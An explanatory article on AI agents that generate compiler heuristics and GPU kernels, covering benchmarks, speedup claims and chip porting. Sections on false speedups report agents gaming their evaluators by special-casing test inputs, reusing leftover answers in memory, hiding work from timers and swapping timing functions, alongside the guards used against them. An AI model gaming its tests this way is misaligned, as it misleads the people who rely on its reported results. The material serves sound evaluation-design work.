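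Adding the autotuner made the search faster. With ten sets of values tried for each rule, Magellan passed 5% in about five hours. Once a rule compiles, the autotuner can test many settings without a new rule or rebuilding the compiler, so each success yields several valid candidates. The share of invalid candidates therefore fell from over 65% to 13%, which does not mean that the model had become better at writing C++.

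Independent evidence supports dividing the work this way. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and programming contests. The most common type of edit was a change to numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors. They also took unfinished programs from the mathematical runs and gave a conventional tuner 24 tries at improving their numbers. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the score that the full run eventually reached. Compiler rules may behave differently, but the result suggests that language models spend much of such a search on work an older and cheaper tool can do.

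Magellan's best size rule also worked on programs outside the search. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, it reduced size by an average of 8.79% relative to LLVM's hand-written rule, compared with 8.52% for MLGO's network. The 8.79% figure is probably the "nearly 9%" in Google's 2026 update. A product that already used the network would shrink by only about another 0.3%, so the main attraction of switching would be that the rule is ordinary code. Chen and colleagues told LLVM developers in 2025 that the rule was ready for production with minimal manual work, but they did not report that any product had adopted it.

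### Inlining for speed

Speed was the harder goal for Magellan, as it had been for MLGO. To score each rule realistically, Chen and colleagues used clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, as the test program. They made the comparison with LLVM's own rule demanding by turning on the compiler's other main optimizations and using a profile of which parts of clang run most often. The autotuner tried 40 sets of values for every rule.

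| Model | Starting rule | Best speed relative to LLVM's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never inline | 2.4% slower |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Never inline | No faster |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Best rule from the Gemini 2.5 Pro run | 0.61% faster |

The first search stopped improving after about 60 rounds. The second used a stronger model and ran for 100 rounds, or about a week, but still did not beat the human rule. Gemini 3 Pro beat it only after the researchers gave the model the best rule from the earlier search. Someone had to decide to combine the two stalled searches, which is the kind of judgement an experienced engineer brings to tuning.

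A gain of 0.61% is worth having at Google's scale, but it was measured on a single program, which also supplied the score during the search. Chen and colleagues tested the size rule far more widely. The winning rule is simple. It makes a quick estimate of a function's cost and sharply raises the limit for calls that run often, sit inside loops or pass constants.

In register allocation, Magellan searched for a rule to set the order in which the compiler handles live ranges. It ended with a rule that gives every live range the same priority. Google's search software ran 0.15% slower with this rule than with LLVM's elaborate hand-written one. Chen and colleagues count this as a match. If they are right, much of the experts' care in setting priorities made little difference to that workload.

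Chen and colleagues also tested Magellan on two problems related to XLA. Its rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a computation did 7% better than hand-made ones. Its rule for dividing a neural network's work among several chips placed fourth in a public contest against 20 teams' entries. They cautioned that they had not yet tested either result inside the full compiler.

### Short code and maintainable code

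Magellan's rule for inlining to reduce code size has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. The new rule counts the instructions in the callee, giving calls and branches three times the weight of the simplest instructions. It inlines tiny functions almost automatically, and it inlines a function of up to 150 instructions if only one place uses it. For other functions, it compares the count with a threshold, which rises for each constant argument and falls if the function has many blocks.

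Chen and colleagues say that engineers can ship and maintain such a rule like any other compiler code, but they also warn that short code is not necessarily maintainable. The 143-line rule is designed only to make programs small, while LLVM's default rule also has to account for speed. Nobody knows whether a generated rule that handled both would still be short.

The published code supports the warning. It stores the threshold as an unsigned number, a type that cannot hold negative values. For a function marked for small size, the threshold starts at 25, drops by 20 because of that mark, and drops by another 5 if the function has many blocks, which leaves zero. If an engineer later raised the last penalty from 5 to 6, the subtraction would wrap around to about 4.3 billion, and the compiler would inline some functions of almost any size. A check that looks as if it prevents this comes after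 the subtraction and has no effect.

The rule for speed has a different flaw. One of its ten settings, a penalty for functions that call themselves, has no effect because the hand-written code around the rule handles those calls and never passes them to it. The autotuner still had to pick a value for the penalty.

Neither flaw affects the reported results, and hand-written compilers contain plenty of similar ones. An engineer can find and fix both by reading the code, which would be impossible with a network's weights. But the evaluator measures only size or speed, so whoever reviews the code has to make sure a rule is safe to edit.

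### Goals, evaluators and reviews

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to run AlphaEvolve. The customer provides a starting algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026). An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." The quote comes from a customer endorsement on Google's own site, but the technical papers describe much the same division of labour.

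Setting the goal can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The goal is easier to set for kernels, because everyone agrees that faster is better. Compiler rules fall somewhere in between. Chrome's engineers, for example, had to choose between size and speed on high-end phones, which a search could not do for them.

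The evaluator needs more engineering because AlphaEvolve will use any shortcut that raises the score. In Gupta and colleagues' work, one policy appeared to beat the best human design by 3% to 4%, but it let written data bypass the cache, which their simulator did not support. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler removed it whenever the team built the simulator to run at full speed. Human researchers had used the simulator for years without exploiting the gap. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports a similar problem with a signal-processing benchmark, whose evaluator let programs score well by cheating until the researchers corrected it.

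Building an evaluator also takes a lot of unglamorous work. A single ArchAgent simulation could take more than 12 hours, and some multi-core simulations took two to four days. The team used shorter runs during the search and kept the long ones for final validation, because some policies that did well in short runs did badly in long ones. Machine maintenance killed simulations that had been running for days, so the engineers built a system to restart them. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* quotes a practitioner who thinks that well-designed environments explain almost all the published successes, although the language models get the attention.

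Agents are starting to take over part of this work too. According to *Arbor* (2026), DuoDiscover looks for things to optimize and for faster substitute tests at the same time, and scores candidates 22 times faster than the real evaluation would. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) adapts it to processor design, where a full evaluation takes over a day. Each agent adjusts its own quick test for screening ideas. The full evaluation remains separate, and the system records how well each quick test agrees with it. Agents can therefore speed up the search, but a quick test is only useful if someone has already built a trustworthy full evaluation.

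People also review the winning code. The automatic tests of AlphaEvolve's version of FlashAttention covered only random inputs, so human experts confirmed that it was correct for every possible input. For ArchAgent, people checked that the policies could be built in hardware, and switched on the policies' parts one at a time to see which ones produced the gain. Gupta and colleagues expect such checks to remain "a key bottleneck". They made the checks easier by penalizing long programs, which shows that engineers can make a search account for reviewers' time by including it in the score.

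*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of what a reviewer needs to know. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but much more slowly. AlphaEvolve ran for 24 hours on 100 TPU chips and made a central operation 2.5 times as fast as the experts' version. Its most valuable edit removed a conversion of numbers to an 8-bit format, which nearly halved the running time of the code at that stage. The edit is safe because the encryption method keeps those numbers between 0 and 255, a range the existing format already covers. Tests on random inputs can support that conclusion but cannot prove it, and Gorantala and colleagues say that automatically proving the old and new code equivalent is an unsolved research problem. A programmer therefore reviews the best program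 before merging it into the library. The reviewer has to understand both the encryption and the chip, the same expertise needed to write the kernel by hand.

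## Agents that write GPU kernels: results and false speedups

AlphaEvolve mostly improved code that already worked. Since early 2025, other systems have used language models to write whole kernels from a plain description of the computation, usually a program in PyTorch, the framework that most AI researchers use. The model writes the kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language whose compiler handles some details. A kernel, unlike a tiling rule, can compute the wrong answer, so an agent has more ways to fool the evaluator.

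### From reference code to a faster kernel

Kernel Forge (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) is a typical system. It runs an ordinary PyTorch model on example inputs and records each operation, including the shapes of its data and PyTorch's output. A language model then writes a CUDA kernel for one of those operations. If the kernel fails to compile, crashes or accesses memory illegally, the system sends the error back to the language model for repair. Once the kernel runs, the system checks its output against PyTorch's and times it. The language model then receives a working kernel and its history, and tries to write a faster one.

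The system also has to choose which kernel to revise. Always taking the fastest would be a mistake, because a new design may run slowly until later changes make it pay off. Kernel Forge keeps every working kernel in a tree, where each revision branches off from its parent, and moves down the tree by choosing the branch with the lowest score:

score = L − C · √(ln N / n)

L is the best running time found in that branch so far, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant. The second term lowers the score of branches the search has seldom visited, so the search can return to a slow design that it has explored little.

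Using 50 revisions per kernel, Kernel Forge produced 14 kernels across four AI models that ran faster than PyTorch's, with speedups of up to 2.83 times. It keeps PyTorch's kernel wherever its own isn't faster. Brodsky and colleagues stress that the check covers only the recorded inputs.

### KernelBench and the choice of baseline

Most early results come from one benchmark, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *KernelBench*. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (level 3). For each task, the evaluator compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs and then times both. The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and also beats a chosen speedup, p:

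fast_p = (1/N) · Σᵢ [kernel i is correct and speedupᵢ > p]

The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 20 of those kernels run faster than PyTorch, including 5 that run more than twice as fast. Its fast₀ is 60%, fast₁ is 20% and fast₂ is 5%.

In February 2025 the best models, with one attempt per task, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. DeepSeek R1 scored 12%, 36% and 2% at the three levels. Many kernels failed to run or gave wrong answers, which Ouyang and colleagues think may be because CUDA made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code. When models could see error messages and timings and try again, fast₁ rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%. More attempts without this feedback helped less reliably. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek V3 rose from 4% to 37% at level 2, but it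 never wrote a correct kernel for any of 34 variants of convolution, a common operation in image models.

All these figures compare the kernels with PyTorch in its ordinary "eager" mode, which runs one operation at a time and writes each result to the GPU's main memory before the next operation reads it back. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, merges operations to avoid some of these reads and writes. It is usually harder to beat than eager mode, but it adds a fixed overhead that matters for very short kernels. At level 1, DeepSeek R1 beat torch.compile on 38% of tasks and eager mode on only 12%.

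An expert's kernel is much harder to beat than either baseline. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 tasks for which engineers had already written fast kernels, in systems such as FlashAttention and the model-serving software vLLM. The experts' kernels ran about 42 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. The first correct kernels written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran about 18 times as fast as PyTorch, but less than half as fast as the experts'.

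PyTorch is especially slow on complete networks, relative to what the hardware allows. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates the shortest possible time for each task on the hardware and finds that PyTorch's eager mode takes 4.3 times that long on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times that long on its complete networks. A kernel that doubled PyTorch's speed on a typical network would still take about 27 times the minimum.

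### A model trained to write CUDA

Within about a year, a specialised model beat torch.compile on nearly every task in KernelBench. For *CUDA Agent* (2026), Dai, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to train ByteDance's Seed1.6 model on 6,000 synthetic tasks. They made most of these by chaining up to five PyTorch operations, and removed any that closely resembled KernelBench's. The agent profiles the PyTorch version, writes a kernel, compiles and tests it, and revises the kernel until it beats torch.compile by at least 5%. It has up to 200 turns to do this.

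If the reward in such training were the raw speedup, a few easy tasks would dominate, because some tasks offer far larger speedups than others. Dai and colleagues instead gave −1 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct one, 2 for beating eager mode by more than 5% and 3 for beating both eager mode and torch.compile by that margin. The model trained with this reward beat torch.compile on 97% of tasks, compared with 60% when the reward was the raw speedup. A version trained to write each kernel in one go, without repeated testing and revision, beat torch.compile on only 14%.

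| Share of tasks faster than torch.compile | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before training | 51% | 16% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 69% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 76% | 52% |
| CUDA Agent | 97% | 100% | 90% |

These figures come from the detailed results. Dai and colleagues give 100%, 100% and 92% in their abstract. Progress since early 2025 is large by either set of figures, although the models in the table all worked in the agent loop, while the early 2025 models had a single attempt.

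The test of correctness was still KernelBench's comparison on five random inputs. To guard against cheating, Dai and colleagues locked the testing scripts so that the agent couldn't edit them, stopped kernels from calling PyTorch's own functions, and gave the agent no web access. These precautions were justified because an earlier system had reported speedups that did not exist.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

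Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced its system in the same week as KernelBench. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that translated PyTorch code into CUDA and then evolved faster versions, much as AlphaEvolve does. The paper reported that the agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and speedups of more than 50x on a few. Sakana also released over 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified.

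Because the code was public, other people could time it. Dai and colleagues cite a post on X from that month in which a user reported that a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was actually three times slower. If both figures use the same baseline, the claim overstated the kernel's speed by a factor of 450.

In a follow-up from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed every test with fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

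Many of the flaws were in the tasks. Some contained redundant operations that a kernel could leave out, and others had outputs that barely changed with the input. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three tasks whose correct output is always zero, so a kernel could skip the computation and return zeros. The benchmark also tested only one input size per task, so a kernel could pass without working on any other size. Such a kernel is much less useful in a real program.

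### How a kernel fools the evaluator

Zhang and colleagues describe a false speedup that depended on the test data. ReLU, an operation used in many neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. KernelBench's random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The evaluator accepted the kernel and recorded a 374-fold speedup.

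A kernel can also pass by reusing a correct answer left in the GPU's memory. If the evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, its output may still be there when the candidate starts. A candidate that allocates space for its output but writes nothing to it can receive the same block of memory, with the right answer already in it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists leftover answers among the shortcuts an evaluator has to block, along with kernels that change PyTorch's precision settings.

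A kernel can also compute the right result but keep the work out of the timed run. NVIDIA's engineers saw many such attempts while building their benchmark, described in *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026). Their evaluator flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own optimizing agent. One kernel used a CUDA feature that records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it. The first run did the arithmetic and passed the correctness check, but the recording had missed the kernel's work, so each replay did nothing and finished almost at once.

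| Trick | Why a simple test accepts it | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Return ReLU's input unchanged | All test inputs are positive | Test negated, larger and much smaller inputs too |
| Return the answer left in memory | PyTorch has just computed it there | Prepare the reference answers in a separate process |
| Save the first answer and return it again | Every timed run uses the same input | Copy the inputs to new addresses before each run |
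| Run the work where the timer doesn't look | The timer covers only the main queue of GPU work | Ban extra queues and wait for all work to finish |
| Replace the timing function | The candidate runs alongside the timer | Check that the function is still the original |
| Calculate at lower precision | The permitted error is too large | Reduce the permitted error |

Lin and colleagues use most of these guards, along with a language model that reads each submission for signs of cheating. They expect agents to find new tricks, so a person reviews any kernel that might become the benchmark's new baseline.

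Agents built on better models still cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested agents on 38 kernel-writing cases. The original agent cheated on 55% of them, a later version produced by automated improvement on 32%, and an agent designed by people on 39%. Researchers who reuse older kernels also have to check for cheating. To compare its results with Sakana's, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took Sakana's fastest kernel for each of 59 tasks, rejected it if it cheated or merely called PyTorch, and tried the next fastest until one passed.

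### An honest kernel against a slow baseline

A correct, properly timed kernel can still have an inflated speedup. KernelBench ran PyTorch with its standard 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves the matrix units on modern NVIDIA chips idle. One line of code switches on TF32, a slightly less precise mode that uses those units and can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. A generated kernel whose only advantage is TF32 then seems to be a large improvement, although any PyTorch user could get the same speed by adding that line.

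Zhang and colleagues retested the same kernels after switching on TF32 for the baseline and adding the hidden tests with larger, smaller and negated inputs. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. At level 2, the fairer baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop, from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests took off only another 0.03. Hidden tests mattered more at level 1, which has more simple operations like ReLU.

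None of the seven models in the study averaged a speedup above 1 at any level. However, each had five separate attempts per task and no feedback, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their work. GPT-5.5 still beat the stronger baseline on about half of all tasks, whereas the best models of early 2025 had beaten the weaker one on fewer than a fifth. The study most clearly shows how much results depend on measurement, since a change to the test cut the headline result by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which KernelBench had ignored, and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch. This can make even a fast kernel unusable if the model no longer fits on the chip.

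### Attention kernels: a week against months

Attention is a hard test because experts have already optimized it heavily. NVIDIA's closed library cuDNN and the open-source FlashAttention-4 each took months of manual tuning for the company's Blackwell chips. In March 2026, NVIDIA tested an agent called AVO against both (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *AVO*). AVO is a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the models inside AlphaEvolve, it decides what to read, what to change and when to run a test. When it stalls, a second mechanism suggests new directions.

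The agent worked for seven days without human help, explored over 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. On causal attention, which processes each word using only that word and those before it, the resulting kernel ran 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was slightly faster for long inputs and about equal for short ones.

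The agent made the kind of changes that specialists make. An attention kernel processes its input in blocks and keeps a running total, which it rescales whenever it finds a new largest value. An earlier version of the agent's kernel checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, which saved some arithmetic but made the threads wait for one another at each check. The agent removed the check and had the kernel rescale every time, multiplying by 1 if nothing had changed. This also allowed a way of keeping memory operations in order with less overhead. The non-causal kernel became 8.1% faster.

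The agent also moved registers between groups of threads. Each of the chip's processors had 2,048 registers to divide in this scheme. The kernel followed FlashAttention-4's pattern, giving 192 to each of the first eight groups, 80 to each of the next four and 48 to each of the last four. Profiling showed that the middle groups were running out and moving values to slower memory, while the first eight had registers to spare. The agent switched to 184, 88 and 56, which kept the total the same, and gained another 2.1% on non-causal attention.

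The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code among its reference material, so a week of machine time did not replace months of expert work from scratch. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how much such material mattered by removing it for two other kernels. The resulting kernels took 2% and 14% longer to run. Removing the mechanism that is triggered when the agent stalls made them 88% and 48% slower. The agent therefore did not depend heavily on the reference material, although the underlying model may have learned much of the same material in training.

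The gains extended beyond the input sizes used in the search. Across 80 combinations of batch size, input length and type of attention, the kernel averaged 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4, though cuDNN was faster in 12 cases. The agent needed only 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to a related form of attention. On a newer operation called Gated DeltaNet, its kernel ran up to 4.1 times as fast as a specialised open-source library, which suggests that agents help most where experts have spent less time. In a shorter experiment of about 11 hours per kernel, however, the agent's code beat the reference code on 60% of test cases for one attention operation and on only 10.5% for another.

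### Experts' kernels and experts' advice

AVO concentrated on a few kernels, whereas Li and colleagues compared code from five models with expert code on all 26 of their tasks. Each model attempted every task twice, once with only the task description and once with added written advice taken from the expert's design. The advice explained the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but gave no source code or tile sizes.

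| Average speed, with the experts' kernels at 100 | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 59 |

On its own, GPT-6 Astra beat the experts by about 15%. This is some of the strongest evidence that a general-purpose model can do the specialist's core task, because the tasks come from software that companies use and Li and colleagues checked the submissions both by hand and automatically. But the comparison favours the agents in one way, because they could tune their kernels to the 85 cases used for scoring, while most of the experts had written theirs for a general library.

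The advice helped every model, including the one that was already ahead. For example, an expert gave a design for Muon, a training method that repeatedly multiplies and updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix. PyTorch updates this large matrix in each of five steps. The expert's design combines the updates in 4,096 by 4,096 matrices first. This works because applying two successive updates, P₀ and then P₁, has the same effect as applying the single update P₁P₀. The kernel then updates the large matrix only twice, once partway through, to stop rounding errors from building up, and once at the end. An autotuner can't find this design by changing settings because the design changes the mathematics.

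Li and colleagues gave agents advice taken from kernels that experts had already written. The best agent gained 24% from it and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 67%, so human expertise still had value in October 2026. But once someone has written down a good design, many agents can use it without consulting the expert again.

### The limit set by the hardware

If agents can beat both PyTorch and the experts, benchmarks need a target that doesn't move. Lin and colleagues use the shortest time the chip would allow:

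T_SOL = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

SOL stands for "speed of light". Boehm's matrix multiplication would have a limit of 4.5 milliseconds, since the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic. The benchmark's 235 problems come from 124 AI models, and each kernel gets a score based on its time T_k and a baseline time T_b:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

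If the chip's minimum time is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 60 scores 50 ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.83, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from this limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the chip's minimum time.

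The limit holds only for the method in the reference code. On Muon, Li and colleagues found that kernels using the shorter calculation ran in less than the supposed minimum time. The formula then gave scores above 1 or below zero, and Li and colleagues decided not to use it.

As of November 11, 2026, a system from Amazon led three of the benchmark's four public rankings. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. Each search began with only the PyTorch definition of its problem, although the agents could read NVIDIA's code library and the web. For each problem, one agent looked through the archive of earlier kernels and told others what to try. Slow kernels again proved useful. One search raised the speedup from 6.25 to 27.36 over 270 steps, 76 of which brought no improvement or made the kernel slower.

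The kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline. A test the day before on Amazon's own machines found them 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile, while the official figure for the same kernels was 4.47. The results differed because torch.compile took about 2.11 times as long as the official baseline, and Amazon's faster chips inflated the result by a further factor of 1.19 (4.47 × 2.11 × 1.19 ≈ 11.2). To their credit, Qu and colleagues use the lower figure as their headline.

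Leading this ranking doesn't show that an agent beats human experts, because the official baselines are PyTorch programs that NVIDIA's agents had optimized, not kernels that engineers wrote by hand. The scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91 do show that the kernels are well on the way to the hardware's limit, since a kernel with a score of 0.82 has closed about 78% of the gap between the baseline and that limit.

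### Where people are still needed

According to the abstract of *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, a talk at the 2026 MLSys conference on machine-learning systems, very few generated kernels "are reliable enough to be used in production without significant human supervision". The speaker did not doubt that models could write fast kernels, and called kernels a strong target for AI because tests can verify them.

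Later results resolve part of this. By October 2026 a general-purpose model could, without advice, write kernels that outperformed those written by experts, and in November all 235 of Amazon's kernels passed the benchmark's official tests. In the final search, people chose neither the designs nor the next steps, though they added approved design hints to some agents' instructions. It would now be hard to argue that engineers must still write the fastest kernels themselves.

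Amazon's own experience supports the speaker on reliability. The agents found ways to cheat during the run, and the team had to add new checks before submitting anything. One kernel gave correct answers on every input size but failed on extreme values, because the results grew too large for its 16-bit number format. The team replaced it with a safe version, even though the ranking gave them a reason to keep the faster one. The change cut the speedup on that problem from 1.62 to about 0.48, which is less than half the baseline's speed.

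Reading the code is no longer a practical way to catch such errors. The median kernel in Amazon's collection has about 7,000 lines, and Qu and colleagues say a person can't audit kernels that long as fast as agents write them. A reader could find the faults in Magellan's compiler rule, which had only 143 lines. For kernels as long as Amazon's, engineers have to put their knowledge into tests that try unusual shapes and extreme values and check for memory errors and signs of cheating.

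Agents have begun to do some of that work too. In Amazon's system, agents monitored the search and repaired faults in the testing software. People approved the repairs, decided which problems should get more computing power, and chose which kernels to publish. Those tasks take people far fewer hours per kernel than writing the code by hand, but Qu and colleagues don't report how many hours their team spent or how long experts would have needed to write the same 235 kernels.

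## Moving AI models to new chips: generated kernels in production

Amazon's agents wrote kernels for a public ranking, but other companies now use agents on software that serves customers. Much of this work is porting, which means getting a model that runs on one maker's chips to run well on another's. Engineers have spent years tuning AI code for NVIDIA's GPUs, and much of that tuning is of little use on other chips. A company that can port quickly can buy whichever chips are cheapest or easiest to get.

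### Why a port took months

AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's B200 chips have almost equal specifications. In a common 16-bit format, the MI350X peaks at 2,300 trillion operations per second and the B200 at 2,250. Both can move up to 8 terabytes a second to and from memory. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD moved the training of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, to the MI350X. The finished version trained models up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port did.

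AMD's tools translate CUDA code into HIP, AMD's own GPU language, and most programs then run with little manual work. But the translated code still contains choices that suited the Nvidia chip it was written for, and these are harder to change.

| NVIDIA B200 | AMD MI350X | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Threads run in groups of 32 | Threads run in groups of 64 | Kernels written for groups of 32 need retuning |
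| Special hardware fetches data well ahead of its use | No equivalent | Kernels do best preparing about two steps ahead, not four to seven |
| Updates to a shared counter meet in one cache | Eight chiplets each have their own cache | Threads should combine their updates first |
| Matrix units handle the TF32 number format | Software has to imitate TF32 | Some matrix multiplications are slower |

Shared counters caused some of the worst slowdowns. One of Meta's kernels checks that the row numbers used to look up data are valid, and every thread that finds invalid ones adds its count to a single total. Threads must take turns updating the total, and on the MI350X each update can involve messages between chiplets. Kernels that rely heavily on such updates could run more than ten times slower there than on the B200. The engineers had each block of 1,024 threads first add up its counts in fast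 on-chip memory, in ten steps that each halve the number of values. One thread then adds the block's sum to the total, which cuts about a million updates per batch to about a thousand. With a fifth of the row numbers invalid, the new kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as the old one and 1.75 times as fast as the B200.

A model also depends on libraries that other specialists maintain. At first, AMD's library for sending data between GPUs was half as fast as NVIDIA's. One of its protocols sent data in 128-byte units, which AMD's 64-byte cache lines split in two, so engineers designed a protocol with 64-byte packets. This and other changes brought the library to within 10% to 15% of NVIDIA's speed.

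Training a model is harder to port than serving it, or running the finished model for users. Training needs additional kernels to compute how the model's weights should change, and it requires large numbers of GPUs to stay synchronized. Engineers can tune each served model individually, but researchers train too many experimental models for anyone to tune each one. Meta began serving models on AMD's GPUs in 2024, two years before Zhang and colleagues described training on them at full scale.

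The work also starts again with new hardware. Shan, Nishball and Xie report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels.

### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. It told investors in a presentation that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get one of the company's internal models working on AMD's MI355X, a liquid-cooled relative of the MI350X, compared with 6 to 12 months by traditional methods. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the presentation, adds that Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernel code with little human help, and that connecting a new chip platform usually takes dozens of engineers several months.

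A footnote in the presentation limited the claim to prompt processing for a single model. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) also reports this limit. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prompt processing consists mostly of large matrix multiplications that keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Generation depends more on memory speed, because the chip must read the model's weights again for each new token. The serving software must also keep track of many users' unfinished answers. Anthropic's claim did not cover generation, training or every kind of performance tuning.

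The comparison therefore exaggerates the time saved. Three days is 60 to 120 times faster than 6 to 12 months, but the longer figure is for bringing up a whole chip platform and the shorter one is for a single stage of serving one model. According to Sina, the port's performance was "usable", which may be well short of what the chip can do. As Boehm found with his matrix multiplication, the last few percentage points of performance can take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

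The result is still impressive. Prompt processing is a large part of serving a model, and the MI355X differs from NVIDIA's chips in most of the ways that make ports slow. But Anthropic chose the example to impress investors, so it probably shows Claude at its best.

The most direct account of a Claude port came four months earlier, though it may describe a different piece of work. At an AMD event in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, explained how the company had evaluated AMD's hardware before committing to it. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that a single engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine running, and left for the weekend. Brown said a graph of the leading model's performance kept "going up and up and up over the weekend". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su,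 said Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help.

In Shan and colleagues' account of the same weekend, Brown himself gave Claude the goal. They say Claude got Anthropic's internal model-serving software running, which sounds broader than prompt processing.

Brown and the investor presentation could be describing the same event, since a weekend is close to "about three days" of work. But Brown spoke of Anthropic's "leading model" and the presentation of an internal one, and neither account mentions the other. It would be a mistake to combine them into a story in which one engineer replaced dozens and Claude wrote all the kernels, because the single engineer comes from Brown's account in July, while the figures of three days and nearly 100% come from the presentation in November.

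Both companies also stood to benefit from the story. Brown spoke a day after Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD said in announcing the deal that Anthropic was already using the MI355X, which suggests that the port was more than a demonstration.

### What Meta's engineers worked out first

Meta's port shows more clearly what people contribute, because Zhang and colleagues describe the engineering in detail. Tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs now train Meta's models, with an average throughput of 101% of the B200's. Agents did much of the work, but engineers first studied the most important kernels and found what made them slow. They then turned what they learned into instructions that agents could apply to the many less important kernels.

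One of the kernels they studied performs a kind of attention. Four changes cut its running time from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds:

- a cheaper formula for one mathematical function
- a limit on the registers each group of threads uses, so that more groups can run at once
- a smaller matrix instruction
- a new order for the tiles, so that neighbouring tiles run on the same chiplet

The same smaller instruction slowed down the kernel's backward pass, the part used to update the model, so the engineers didn't use it there. An agent needs to test for exceptions like this. Agents applied similar lessons to both hand-written and compiler-generated kernels, making them 1.6 to 2 times as fast. They also applied the fix for shared counters to other kernels, making them up to 4 times as fast.

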